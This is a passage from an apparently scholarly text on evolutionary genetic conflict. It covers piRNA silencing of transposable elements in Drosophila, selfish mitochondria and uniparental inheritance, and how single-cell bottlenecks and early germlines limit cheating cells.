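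The closely related *D. simulans* remained free of the P element for several more decades. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016), in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*, tested 631 samples from three continents and found that the element was rare in 2006 and common by 2014. In crosses, about 19% of strains induced dysgenesis, 54% were susceptible to it and 27% were resistant. Of the 48 resistant strains, 18 had only incomplete copies of the element. Copies too incomplete to move by themselves thus seem able to supply protective piRNAs.

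Wierzbicki and colleagues introduced the usual *D. melanogaster* version of the P element into laboratory populations of *D. simulans*, and it spread rapidly. The version found in *D. simulans* differs from it by one letter, which had suggested that the element needed a mutation before it could spread in that species. Because the usual version spread without the mutation, Wierzbicki and colleagues attribute the delay before the P element invaded *D. simulans* to the rarity of transfers between species. The variants in wild flies point to a single transfer, most likely around Tasmania.

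### The trap model

Flies inherit protection through maternal piRNAs, but the first protected fly must have got its piRNAs some other way. In the *trap model*, an element multiplies until one copy happens to land in a piRNA cluster, and the resulting piRNAs silence every copy in that individual.

If clusters fill 3% of the genome and insertions land at random, each insertion has a 3% chance of hitting one. On average, the first hit comes at about the 33rd insertion (1/0.03), but the number varies widely. The chance of no hit after *n* insertions is 0.97ⁿ, so about half of all invasions would have a hit by the 23rd insertion, and about 5% would have none after 100.

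One hit protects one fly, but its offspring may not inherit the protective copy. If a cluster insertion has a frequency of 0.5 in the population, a quarter of individuals lack it. With two such insertions at different sites, 6.25% lack both. In general, the fraction of individuals with no cluster insertion is

∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the frequency of the *i*th insertion. When there are many rare insertions, averaging *m* per individual, this is close to *e*⁻ᵐ. An average of one leaves 37% of individuals unprotected, and an average of four leaves about 2%. In Kofler's simulations, invasions stopped at roughly four cluster insertions per individual, whatever the transposition rate or population size. The element then remained under unstable control until one cluster insertion happened to spread to the whole population.

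If clusters make up 3% of the genome and insertions land at random, an individual with four cluster insertions should carry about 130 copies of the element. In the laboratory populations of *D. melanogaster* that Wierzbicki and colleagues followed, the P element levelled off at about 20 copies per set of chromosomes, or 40 per fly. Part of the gap may arise because the P element inserts preferentially into a cluster near the tip of the X chromosome.

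A preference for inserting into piRNA clusters is puzzling, since it hastens the element's own silencing. In *The impact of insertion bias into piRNA clusters*, Pritam, Scarpa and colleagues (2025) simulated competition between elements with different preferences. A preference for clusters reduced the harm to the host, but elements that tended to insert elsewhere outcompeted those that tended to insert into clusters. The preference helped an element only when its insertions were harmful and there was no recombination. Without recombination, an element stays in the same line of descent as the host it harms, so it shares the host's fate and benefits from harming it less.

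### Testing the trap model

Some experiments directly support the model. Wierzbicki and Kofler (2023), in *The composition of piRNA clusters in Drosophila melanogaster deviates from expectations*, cite work on flies that lost the element ZAM from *flamenco*. ZAM became active again, and the flies later regained control of it, probably because a copy had inserted into a germline cluster.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with it. Gebert, Neubert and colleagues (2021), in *Large Drosophila germline piRNA clusters are evolutionarily labile*, disabled the three largest germline clusters of *D. melanogaster*, deleting two and removing the start site of the third. The flies lost 42% of their piRNAs against transposable elements, and 23 families of elements lost more than three-quarters of theirs. Yet the flies' eggs hatched as often as those of normal flies. The affected families did not produce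 more transcripts, and their copy numbers had not risen after more than two years. By contrast, none of the eggs hatched when mothers lacked Rhino or Aubergine, so the flies still needed the piRNA pathway. Clusters also appear and disappear quickly during evolution. Of 61 clusters traced across fly species, 45 occurred in only one, and none was older than about 7.3 million years.

The experiment tested whether large clusters maintain control over elements long present in the genome, some of which may have had no working copies left. It could not show how control first arises. Gebert and colleagues suggest that copies scattered across the genome produce many of the necessary piRNAs, although small clusters may contribute too. Their result does not extend to *flamenco*, which flies need for fertility.

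Wierzbicki and Kofler tested the model by counting copies of transposable elements in five strains of *D. melanogaster*. Under the model, silencing should stop each family from spreading after a few cluster insertions, however many copies it has elsewhere. But families with more copies outside the clusters also had more inside them, as expected if clusters had no special effect.

In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations*, Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler (2024) started a new invasion in the laboratory by introducing the P element into a third species, *D. erecta*. Two populations soon produced piRNAs against it. In the third, the element kept multiplying for more than 50 generations, even though some copies had landed in piRNA clusters and the flies made siRNAs against it.

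Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, followed three populations of *D. melanogaster* for over 100 generations. In two, large numbers of piRNAs appeared between generations 25 and 40, and the number of P-element copies levelled off. In the third, it levelled off without piRNAs, at only about seven copies per set of chromosomes. Most of these copies had lost their middle section, and only 2% were complete. The shortened copies can still move by using the enzyme that complete copies make, and some probably produce proteins that block that enzyme. They apparently limited the element's spread without any response from the host.

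In *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity*, Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues (2026) found another way for silencing to begin. They studied Tirant, a retrovirus-like element that entered *D. melanogaster* in the mid-20th century. In most of the strains they examined, Tirant had landed in *flamenco* in the antisense direction, as the trap model predicts. But an antisense copy in the tail end of an ordinary gene's transcript worked equally well. When the researchers inserted a signal that ended the transcript before the Tirant copy, Tirant piRNAs fell more than 30-fold and silencing failed. An artificial gene containing a piece of Tirant also silenced the element when the piece was antisense, but not when it was reversed.

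Under their *extended trap model*, any sufficiently active gene can therefore be a trap. The model applies to the somatic cells of the ovary, and germline cells may work differently. Something similar may occur in mammals, since researchers have linked one antisense insertion in a koala gene to piRNAs against a retrovirus now spreading among koalas. The figure of 33 insertions is best treated as a simple model's estimate, because an insertion in a cluster can start silencing but is sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

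### Silencing sex-chromosome drivers

Small RNAs also suppress some meiotic drivers. Vedanayagam (2025) reviews the known cases in *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis*. The X chromosome of *D. melanogaster* carries many copies of the gene *Stellate*, probably the remnant of an old driver. Related sequences on the Y chromosome produce piRNAs that destroy *Stellate* transcripts. If a male lacks these sequences, protein crystals form in the cells that should become sperm, his chromosomes fail to separate properly, and he is sterile.

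A son receives his Y chromosome from his father, so his mother cannot have put piRNAs made from it into the egg. However, mothers deposit piRNAs against a transposable element, and a piece of that element lies next to the Y-chromosome sequences. These piRNAs trigger the production of piRNAs against *Stellate*.

*D. simulans* uses siRNAs to suppress a different family of X-chromosome drivers, the *Dox* genes. The gene *Nmy* makes an RNA that folds back on itself, and an enzyme cuts it into siRNAs that guide the destruction of *Dox* transcripts. Males without *Nmy* have offspring with a skewed sex ratio, and males without a related suppressor, *Tmy*, are sterile. Two sister species have 22 additional *Dox* copies between them, along with new suppressors that also make folded RNAs. This looks like the result of repeated rounds of drive and suppression. One driver in *D. simulans* is a modified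 copy of the gene for Rhino, the protein that helps to transcribe piRNA clusters.

### A record of past elements and a reciprocator's memory

Biologists often call piRNA clusters a memory of past invasions by transposable elements. This memory is inherited both as DNA and as piRNAs. Either parent can pass on the DNA in a cluster, which lasts until mutation destroys it. The piRNAs in the egg come only from the mother, and each generation of females has to make them again.

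The second form can persist without any change in DNA. *Environmentally-Induced Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance* describes how inherited piRNAs turned an inactive stretch of repeated DNA into a working cluster, which then stayed active for over 200 generations. But not every cluster needs inherited piRNAs. *Rapid disassembly and Piwi-independent reassembly of Drosophila piRNA cluster heterochromatin* reports that flies made piRNAs from their father's copy of a major cluster even when their mothers had deposited none from it.

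The piRNA system records an element's sequence, whereas a tit-for-tat player records what its partner did. The system therefore treats two copies with the same sequence alike, even if one moves often and the other has never moved. Its response does vary somewhat with behaviour, because the ping-pong cycle speeds up when an element makes more transcripts. But tit-for-tat resumes cooperation after a single cooperative move, while the host does not let an element move again once it becomes inactive.

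The system also gives individual copies no advantage for transposing less. When one copy lands in a cluster, all the copies are silenced, including those that stayed where they were. Retaliation in a repeated game, by contrast, falls on the partner that defected. Pritam and colleagues note that in earlier models, lower transposition rates evolved only under limited conditions, such as little recombination.

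Silencing benefits the host even without any future exchange with the element. When Rafanel and colleagues let Tirant become active in females, about 5% fewer of their eggs hatched. Silencing prevents that loss immediately. So although "memory" is a fair description of how the system works, the system is a case of policing rather than reciprocity.

A silenced copy, like an ordinary gene, can become more common only by chance or if its carriers do well, so policing has in effect given it a shared fate with the rest of the genome. Over time, mutations destroy its ability to move. The element mainly escapes this by transferring to a species that has no small RNAs matching it. The P element has done this twice in about a century, first from *D. willistoni* to *D. melanogaster* and then to *D. simulans*.

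## Mitochondria and chloroplasts inherited from one parent

Small RNAs control the DNA in the nucleus, but mitochondria and chloroplasts have their own DNA. A cell usually holds hundreds or thousands of copies, and no process like meiosis divides them evenly between daughter cells. A copy that replicates faster can become more common in the cell even if it supplies less energy. In most sexual species, however, offspring get their mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, and the same is true of chloroplasts in most plants and algae. This *uniparental inheritance* stops a harmful copy from spreading to other lines of descent. It also creates a conflict with the nucleus, because most organelle genes can spread only through females.

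### How a harmful organelle spreads

Suppose two gametes of equal size fuse, one carrying normal mitochondria and the other a mutant type that replicates twice as fast. Mutants start as 1/2 of the mitochondria in the fertilized cell, but they leave two copies for every normal copy, so their share rises to 2/3. If random sharing at cell division leaves each new gamete with only one type, 2/3 of the gametes carry the mutant.

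If the mutant also reduces the cell's number of offspring by a fraction *s*, its frequency while it is rare multiplies each generation by

(2/3)/(1/2) × (1 − *s*) = (4/3)(1 − *s*)

The mutant spreads if this is greater than 1, that is, if *s* is less than 1/4. Under uniparental inheritance, each cell starts with a single type, so the mutant has no other type to displace. Its frequency is then multiplied by 1 − *s*, and it declines for any positive *s*.

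| Cost *s* | Change per generation, both parents contribute | Change per generation, one parent contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +20% | −10% |
| 20% | +7% | −20% |
| 30% | −7% | −30% |

The mutant can replace the normal type even if this leaves every cell 20% worse off. The normal type persists only if cells with nothing but mutants do much worse than mixed cells, losing more than about 47% of their offspring.

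Hastings (1992), in *Population genetic aspects of deleterious cytoplasmic genomes*, simulated a similar process with 100 mitochondria per cell. The mutant invaded under a wide range of conditions and could push the population's fitness below 5% of its original level. It spread less easily when there were more cell divisions between one fertilization and the next. Each division distributes mitochondria at random, so some daughter cells receive no mutants. These cells grow best, and after enough divisions they take over. A mutant that replicated 20% faster but had a fifth of the normal metabolic activity could invade only if there were at most 19 divisions. One with four-fifths of the normal activity could invade with about 90.

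### Selfish mitochondria in yeast, worms and flies

Baker's yeast is well suited to testing these ideas because it inherits mitochondria from both parents and can live without respiration. Cells that cannot respire form small colonies, so geneticists call them *petites*. According to *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?*, petites arise at a frequency of about 1%. Some carry "hypersuppressive" mitochondrial DNA, which up to 100% of the offspring can inherit in a cross with normal cells.

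Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, built yeast strains whose cells contained both normal mitochondrial DNA and mutants that destroy the ability to respire, then grew them in populations of different effective sizes. Yeast lost the ability to respire only in the small populations, where selection among cells was too weak to offset the mutants' advantage within cells. As a control, they followed mitochondrial mutations that give resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. These showed no tendency to become more or less common in any population, so small population size alone does not make every mitochondrial mutation spread.

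Sex should help harmful mitochondria to spread, as it does transposable elements. Harrison, MacLean and colleagues tested this in *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast* and found that mitochondria unable to respire spread rapidly through sexual populations of yeast but not asexual ones.

Uniparental inheritance does not stop competition among the mitochondria that a mother passes on. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can carry *uaDf5*, a mitochondrial genome that has lost about 3,100 letters of DNA, including all or part of four protein-coding genes. *Regulation of Mitochondrial Genome Inheritance by Autophagy and Ubiquitin-Proteasome System* reports that *uaDf5* cannot sustain a worm by itself but persists at about 60% of the mitochondrial DNA. Affected worms lay eggs more slowly and have slower sperm. *A persistent mitochondrial deletion reduces fitness and sperm performance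 in heteroplasmic populations* reports that egg-laying is more impaired in worms with a larger share of *uaDf5*.

Selection works in opposite directions within and between these worms. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* reports that the share of mitochondrial genomes with a deletion rises steadily as a worm develops. Worms with a larger share reproduce less, and the earliest germ cells also reduce the share. Researchers disagree about how the deletion persists. Several groups attribute it to preferential replication, while others doubt this because the deletion's share stays so stable. The worm's response to mitochondrial stress also helps to maintain the deletion. *Regulation of defective mitochondrial DNA accumulation and transmission in C. elegans* reports that *uaDf5* persists at lower levels in worms without this response.

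A related worm, *C. briggsae*, carries similar deletions, which Clark, Howe and colleagues (2012) describe in *Selfish Little Circles* as widespread in natural populations and harmful to the worms. For *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) kept worms from six natural strains in populations of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 for up to 50 generations. The selfish DNA spread in small populations but not in large ones, as in yeast.

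Hansong Ma and Patrick O'Farrell put different mitochondrial genomes into the same fruit flies and watched them compete over generations. One genome had a mutation that makes it fail at high temperature. When its rival was a closely related normal genome, selection eliminated the mutant. When its rival was a more distant genome that could still perform the function the mutant had lost, the mutant rose from about 20% to 90% within four generations. The functional genome became too rare to keep the flies alive, and the population died. *A battle for transmission* adds that a few such lines survived because the two genomes had exchanged DNA, producing a combined version with a working copy of the damaged gene.

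In another pairing, the two forces balanced. A defective genome from *Drosophila melanogaster* stayed at about 95%, and a functional one from *D. yakuba* at about 5%, for more than 70 generations at a temperature where flies with only the defective genome could not survive. Researchers then removed pieces of the nuclear genome to see which ones affected the balance. *A Genome-wide Screen Reveals that Reducing Mitochondrial DNA Polymerase Can Promote Elimination* reports that the functional genome made up a larger share of mitochondrial DNA in flies with less of the enzyme that copies it, so nuclear genes can influence which mitochondrial genome becomes more common.

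Healthy cells also favour working mitochondria. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication competition drives the selective mtDNA inheritance in Drosophila ovary*, made individual mitochondrial genomes visible in fly ovaries. During a short stage of egg development, the share of a harmful variant fell, although its copy number did not, because the healthier variant replicated more often. This may be because mitochondria must import their replication proteins, which nuclear genes encode, and poorly working mitochondria import fewer. *Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection* discusses this possibility for yeast, but notes that yeast lack the signalling pathway proposed in flies.

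This form of selection rewards current performance, as a reciprocator might, but needs no record of past dealings. It can fail when a defective genome has a strong enough advantage in replication, as in Ma and O'Farrell's flies.

### Why inheritance from one parent evolved

The experiments support the policing theory's premise that mixing organelles from two parents lets selfish ones spread. Under the theory, a nuclear gene could gain by keeping the other gamete's organelles out. Laurence Hurst and William Hamilton published a version in 1992, and Law and Hutson modelled a similar process around the same time. In *Sex, Sexes and Selfish Elements*, Hurst describes the process as the spread of a "nuclear enforcer" of uniparental inheritance.

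Hurst and Hamilton used the theory to explain why many species with equal-sized gametes have two *mating types*, which can fuse only with each other. If one gamete must give up its organelles, gametes benefit from choosing a partner of the other type. Ciliates and some fungi mate without mixing their cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and often have many mating types. Hurst saw this as evidence for the theory, because these species have no organelle conflict to prevent.

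Hastings modeled when such an enforcer would spread. He assumed that a gene that shuts out the other gamete's cytoplasm halves the fertilized cell's supply, and therefore its fitness. The gene can still spread because random sharing sometimes leaves it in a cell with only normal mitochondria, and it then keeps selfish mitochondria out of that cell's descendants. It spreads if selfish mitochondria have already reduced the population's average fitness below one half. If the gene reduced fitness by less, it could spread before the population's fitness fell that far.

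The enforcer gene does not take over completely in this model. As it spreads, selfish mitochondria become rarer, so it prevents less damage. The gene and its rival then settle at stable frequencies. Yet nearly all sexual species have uniparental inheritance. Christie, Schaerf and Beekman (2015), in *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria*, conclude that in existing models of the policing theory and its older rivals, uniparental inheritance spreads under realistic assumptions but cannot replace inheritance from both parents.

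One rival theory is that uniparental inheritance helps selection clear harmful mutations. Suppose that 40% of one parent's mitochondria are mutant and none of the other's are. If both parents contribute equally, every offspring has about 20%, so selection has little variation to act on. If only one parent contributes, some families have 40% and others none, so selection can remove the worse ones. In the models in *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes* (Christie and Beekman, 2016), uniparental inheritance slows the build-up of harmful mutations and helps beneficial ones accumulate. Another theory is that uniparental inheritance keeps together mitochondrial and nuclear genes that have adapted to each other.

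Christie and colleagues proposed that mixing different organelles in a cell is itself harmful. Mice with two different but normal types of mitochondrial DNA have physiological and behavioural abnormalities. In the model, cells lose fitness in proportion to how mixed they are, even when neither type is better than the other. A gene for uniparental inheritance replaces the gene for inheritance from both parents at every parameter value tested. As it spreads, it produces more gametes that contain only one type. When gametes that still mix organelles meet ones with a different type, their offspring are more mixed than before and do worse. The advantage of uniparental inheritance therefore grows as it becomes common, whereas in Hastings's model it shrinks. When mutations are harmful, however, strong selection against the mutants can stop the gene from taking over.

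If Christie and colleagues are right, uniparental inheritance need not have evolved as policing, although it still limits selfish organelles. Ågren and colleagues favour the policing theory but accept that other factors may have contributed. In their model, the fusion of equal-sized gametes strongly favoured selfish organelles and then uniparental inheritance. The question is hard to settle by comparing living species, because all those with equal-sized gametes seem to have uniparental inheritance already.

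### How cells remove one parent's organelles

Animals usually inherit mitochondria from the mother, partly because sperm are smaller than eggs and bring few mitochondria. Fruit flies also destroy the mitochondrial DNA in developing sperm, and the egg breaks down the sperm's mitochondria after fertilization. Mammals mark and destroy the father's mitochondria in the embryo.

The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* shows most clearly that gamete size doesn't fully explain why organelles are inherited from one parent. Its two mating types, plus and minus, make gametes of the same size and shape, and each contributes one chloroplast. The DNA in the minus parent's chloroplast disappears within one to two hours of fusion, yet mitochondria come from the minus parent. A gene that simply excluded the other gamete's cytoplasm, like the one in Hastings's model, could not produce this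 pattern. Ågren and colleagues suggest that each organelle caused a separate conflict and that enforcement evolved twice.

Joo, Kariyawasam and colleagues (2022) identified the protein that protects the plus parent's chloroplast DNA, Otu2p, in *Sex-linked deubiquitinase establishes uniparental transmission of chloroplast DNA*. As gametes form, cells mark certain proteins for destruction, including those that make up the channels through which a chloroplast imports other proteins. Otu2p prevents this destruction. Levels of the channel proteins fell by more than 60% in minus gametes but did not fall significantly in plus gametes.

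When Joo and colleagues added the Otu2p gene to minus gametes, up to 86% of fertilized cells kept chloroplast DNA from both parents. When they removed the gene from plus gametes, about 85% of cells kept both sets, though the researchers had expected both to disappear and the cells to die. When they used a drug to protect the channel proteins in either gamete, that gamete's chloroplast DNA survived, and the untreated gamete's DNA disappeared in more than 80% of cells. The cell therefore destroys chloroplast DNA mainly when one chloroplast is better equipped than the other. Earlier experiments also showed that the minus DNA survives more often if ultraviolet light has damaged the plus gamete.

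Joo and colleagues see two possible origins for this system. The plus mating type may have gained a way to favour its own chloroplasts, which would itself be a selfish trait. Or the system may have evolved from ordinary quality control, in which cells remove poorly functioning organelles. In either case, the mechanism does not detect whether a chloroplast replicates too fast.

Exclusion of paternal mitochondria is rarely perfect, and *leakage* from the father can depend on genes. Parakatselaki, Zapri and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal leakage of mitochondrial DNA is genetically controlled in Drosophila*, crossed females from 15 wild-derived lines of *D. simulans* with males of a related species. They found the father's mitochondrial DNA in 570 of 2,443 offspring, including about half of the sons but only 1.3% of the daughters. The rate ranged from 11% to 47% among the mothers' lines, and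 lines with high leakage also had high leakage in a second experiment. Estimated heritability was at least 0.46. Selection could therefore change how strictly flies exclude paternal mitochondria, though leakage is much rarer within a species, at an estimated 0.66% in laboratory crosses of *D. simulans*.

Some leakage of organelles from the other parent may be useful. *Optimal Organelle Inheritance Strategies Under Different Changing Environments and Mutational Pressures* (García-Pascual, Nordbotten and Johnston, 2026) reports simulations in which strict inheritance from one parent was best at removing harmful mutations in a constant environment. But strict inheritance also eliminated variants that would have been useful after the environment changed, while leakage preserved them. The model leaves out conflict with nuclear genes, so it doesn't weigh this benefit against the risk of selfish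 organelles.

### Genes that gain only through females

Cosmides and Tooby pointed out in 1981 that genes inherited by different routes favour different traits in the same body. Inheritance from one parent therefore puts organelle genes in conflict with most nuclear genes.

In plants that make both seeds and pollen, this can favour mitochondrial genes that destroy pollen. Suppose a plant normally makes 100 seeds and fathers 100 more through its pollen. A mitochondrial mutation stops it from making pollen, and it uses the saved resources to make 10 extra seeds. The mutation spreads because it passes to 110 seeds instead of 100. But the plant passes on fewer copies of its nuclear genes. A nuclear gene with one copy in the plant would normally reach half of the 200 offspring, or 100, but now reaches only half of the 110 seeds, or 55.

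A nuclear *restorer* gene, which brings back pollen production, therefore spreads among plants with the mutation. Its advantage grows as these plants become common, because pollen is then scarce and each remaining pollen producer fathers more seeds. Biologists call this loss of pollen production *cytoplasmic male sterility*, and restorers often hide it. Ågren and colleagues report that it rarely appears in wild populations of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* but does appear in crosses with the related *M. nasutus*, much as crosses reveal suppressed meiotic drivers.

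Animal mitochondria seem to cause less conflict, perhaps because they have so few genes. But selection still cannot directly remove a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males. Biologists call this effect the *mother's curse*. Unlike male sterility in plants, it doesn't require the mutation to benefit females, because a mutation that makes no difference to them can become common by chance.

Patel, Miriyala and colleagues (2016), in *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility*, found a mitochondrial mutation in fruit flies that weakens an enzyme needed for respiration and disrupts sperm development. Some nuclear backgrounds restore the males' fertility. *Toward the Development of the Trojan Female Technique in Pest Insects* reports that the type of mitochondria also affects reproductive output specifically in males in the seed beetle *Acanthoscelides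 obtectus*.

The Trojan female technique would use the mother's curse to control pests. Females released into a population would reproduce normally but pass on mitochondria that make their sons less fertile. Selection would be slow to remove such mitochondria. Wolff, Gemmell and colleagues (2017) tested this in laboratory populations of fruit flies in *Introduction of a male-harming mitochondrial haplotype via 'Trojan Females' achieves population suppression*, and the populations shrank after the harmful type was introduced. Nuclear genes that restore male fertility could weaken the method over time, as suppressors can weaken an engineered gene drive.

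The bacterium *Wolbachia*, which lives inside the cells of many insects, also passes from mothers to offspring through eggs. In several species it kills male embryos. The bacteria in a son cannot pass to the next generation, so they lose nothing by killing him, and his death can leave more food for sisters that carry the same bacteria. Male-killing has reduced males of the Great Eggfly butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*, to a few percent of the population.

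Nuclear genes can evolve to suppress the effect, as they do with male sterility in plants. A gene that keeps sons alive has the same kind of advantage as a suppressor of X-chromosome drive, and that advantage is very large when males are this rare. Ågren and colleagues note that such genes can restore males within a few generations.

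## Single-cell bottlenecks and the separate germline

Most animals and plants grow from a single cell, usually a fertilized egg. This *single-cell bottleneck* keeps rival lineages of cells out of the same body, much as inheritance from one parent keeps rival lineages of mitochondria out of the same cell. Many animals also set aside a germline early in life. Both arrangements give the cells of a body a shared fate.

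### What a single founding cell changes

If *N* unrelated cells found a body, their relatedness is about 1/*N*, as in Frank's groups of strangers. If one cell founds it, relatedness starts at 1 but falls as cells mutate during growth. A single-cell bottleneck restores it in every generation. Suppose a tenth of a parent's reproductive cells carry a cheating mutation. If each offspring grows from one cell, a tenth of the offspring are wholly mutant and the rest are wholly normal. If each grows from ten random cells, about two-thirds of the offspring contain both kinds of cell.

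| Cells that found each offspring | Offspring containing both types | Share of the variation that lies between bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% |

When each offspring grows from a single cell, the within-group term of Price's equation is zero at the start of growth. A wholly mutant body has no cooperative cells to exploit, so it suffers the mutation's full harm, and selection between bodies removes the mutation. A mutant lineage can still spread inside the body where it first appears, but it loses that advantage after one generation.

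Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that a bottlenecked life cycle makes a body a unit. In a later edition of *The Selfish Gene* he compared two imaginary seaweeds, one that spreads when pieces of any size break off and one that releases single-celled spores. In the first seaweed, growth and reproduction are the same process. Each piece keeps whatever mixture of cells it broke off with, so cells in one plant may differ as much as cells in different plants. In the second, each plant has a definite beginning, and its cells share nearly all their genes and pass them on through the same spores. Each plant also builds its body from scratch, so a mutation in a spore can change how every part develops, while a broken-off piece can only modify the organs it already has. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) also lists this developmental flexibility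 as a possible benefit of the bottleneck.

### Amoebae without a bottleneck

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of cells crawl together and build a fruiting body. About 20% of them die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top of it. Cells from different lineages can join the same fruiting body, and a lineage cheats if it produces more than its share of the spores.

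In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues reported an experiment in which such cells evolved at low relatedness. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The researchers started 24 lines from one clone. In each of 31 rounds they mixed a line's spores thoroughly and spread a million of them on a new plate, so that a new mutant usually had neighbours without its mutation. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the researchers mixed the two. On average, 31% of the cells in a line gave rise to clones that could not build a fruiting body by themselves, and in one line 69% did. Many of these were *obligate cheaters*, which depend on other lineages to make spores.

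The study had no matching set of lines evolving at high relatedness. Instead, the researchers measured how often obligate cheaters arise. They grew 90 lines and repeatedly restarted each from a single randomly chosen amoeba, so that selection had little effect. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, none of the lines lost the ability to fruit in almost a thousand generations each, or roughly 90,000 in total. If the loss happened once in 30,000 generations, the chance of never seeing it would be about 5% (e⁻³), so the true rate is probably lower.

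From this limit, the researchers calculated that amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before obligate cheaters destroyed cooperation. For comparison, 45 doublings turn one cell into 35 trillion, roughly the number in a human body. The calculation does not cover *facultative cheaters*, which exploit others in a mixture but build normal fruiting bodies alone. Clonal growth leaves them no one to exploit but does not select against them.

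Wild amoebae fit the calculation. Relatedness within their fruiting bodies averages 0.98, and researchers found no obligate cheaters among more than 2,000 wild clones. *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity* later reported an experiment in which cheating mutants spread at low relatedness, but not when researchers controlled the growth and dispersal of clones to keep relatedness high.

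Walker and colleagues sequenced the 24 evolved lines and found 15 different mutations in a single gene, *grlG*, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also checked whether amoebae that cannot fruit simply grow better as single cells, using a parallel experiment in which nine lines were moved to new plates every 48 hours, before they could build fruiting bodies. Clones unable to fruit hardly increased, so something in the multicellular stage must favour them, most likely the opportunity to cheat.

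Relatedness can also affect evolution in ways unrelated to cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low relatedness for ten social generations. One strain prevailed in every high-relatedness population, while three predominated in every low-relatedness one, a difference that cheating did not explain.

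### A fungus with and without fusion

The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* allows a more direct comparison. It grows as a network of threads, and threads from different spores can fuse and share their nuclei. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved eight lines of a strain that fuses freely and eight of a mutant that cannot fuse. They transferred 1% of the spores to fresh medium 31 times, over about 205 generations.

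Spore production fell in all eight fusing lines, on average to a third of the ancestor's, and did not change significantly in the lines that could not fuse. Every fusing line contained cheaters that made fewer spores when grown alone. One made about 1/64 as many as the ancestor, and another about 1/7. Yet most cheaters increased their share when mixed with the ancestor, mainly by reducing the ancestor's output. Crosses showed that single mutations in the nucleus caused the cheating.

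The two strains differed in more than their ability to fuse, so Bastiaans and colleagues also tested two of the cheaters against a version of the ancestor with which they could not fuse. The cheaters lost their advantage, but they did no worse than the ancestor, although their poor growth alone would predict that they would. They may therefore also have used nutrients or enzymes that leaked from their neighbours. This may explain why three of the eight lines that could not fuse also contained low-yielding types, at frequencies of 4%, 12% and 48%. Ten transfers later, all three frequencies had risen.

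All 16 lines passed through single-celled spores at every transfer, but this bottleneck did not protect the fusing lines, because their nuclei mixed again as soon as the spores germinated. A bottleneck works only if the descendants of different founding cells then stay apart. In nature, *Neurospora* keeps them apart with recognition genes that restrict fusion to close relatives, a form of policing that protects the shared fate the bottleneck creates.

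### Which groups became permanent bodies

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species. In 149 of them, groups form clonally, when daughter cells stay with their parent, and in the other 19, separate cells come together. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become *obligately* multicellular, meaning that they cannot complete their life cycle as single cells, but none of the five others had. If the way groups form made no difference, all nine would fall among the clonal lineages less than 1% of the time.

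Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had roughly 100 times as many cells, but this difference was not statistically significant because it varied widely and rested on few independent origins. Relatedness in groups that form by aggregation can be as high as 0.98, so Fisher and colleagues infer that even a small departure from clonality matters.

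Life in water, rather than clonality, might explain part of the pattern. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (2020) reports that every lineage in its data that became multicellular in water forms clonal groups, while two-thirds of those that became multicellular on land form groups by aggregation. Fungi help to separate the effects of environment and clonality, since they became multicellular on land, form clonal groups and include obligately multicellular species, but they are only one lineage.

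### What an early germline adds

A bottleneck sorts mutants between generations, but within a lifetime any cell that can still become an egg or sperm can gain by outcompeting its neighbours. Separating the germline from the soma early leaves fewer such cells, because somatic cells leave no descendants in the next generation.

In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, two cells become the founders of the germline after four rounds of division. In mice the germline separates from the other cells about six and a half days after fertilization, and in humans after several weeks. When researchers removed the germline founders from nematode and sea urchin embryos, the animals developed normally but their gonads contained no gametes.

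Mutations that occur before the germline separates from the soma can still enter both. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* found such mutations in six of 127 fathers of children with developmental disorders. Each of the six had a disease-causing mutation that arose when he was an early embryo and was present in between 0.7% and 14.8% of his sperm. Almost all the other mutations the researchers detected appeared in only one sperm each.

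Leo Buss argued in 1987 that conflict between cells produced the early germline. In his account, a mutation that makes cells join the germline earlier reaches the gametes before competing variants, and the offspring separate their germlines earlier too. Howe and colleagues object that the first animals probably had so few cells that cheating mutations seldom arose before reproduction. They suggest that germ cells first became distinct because specialization made the group more productive, and that conflict may later have favoured separating them earlier.

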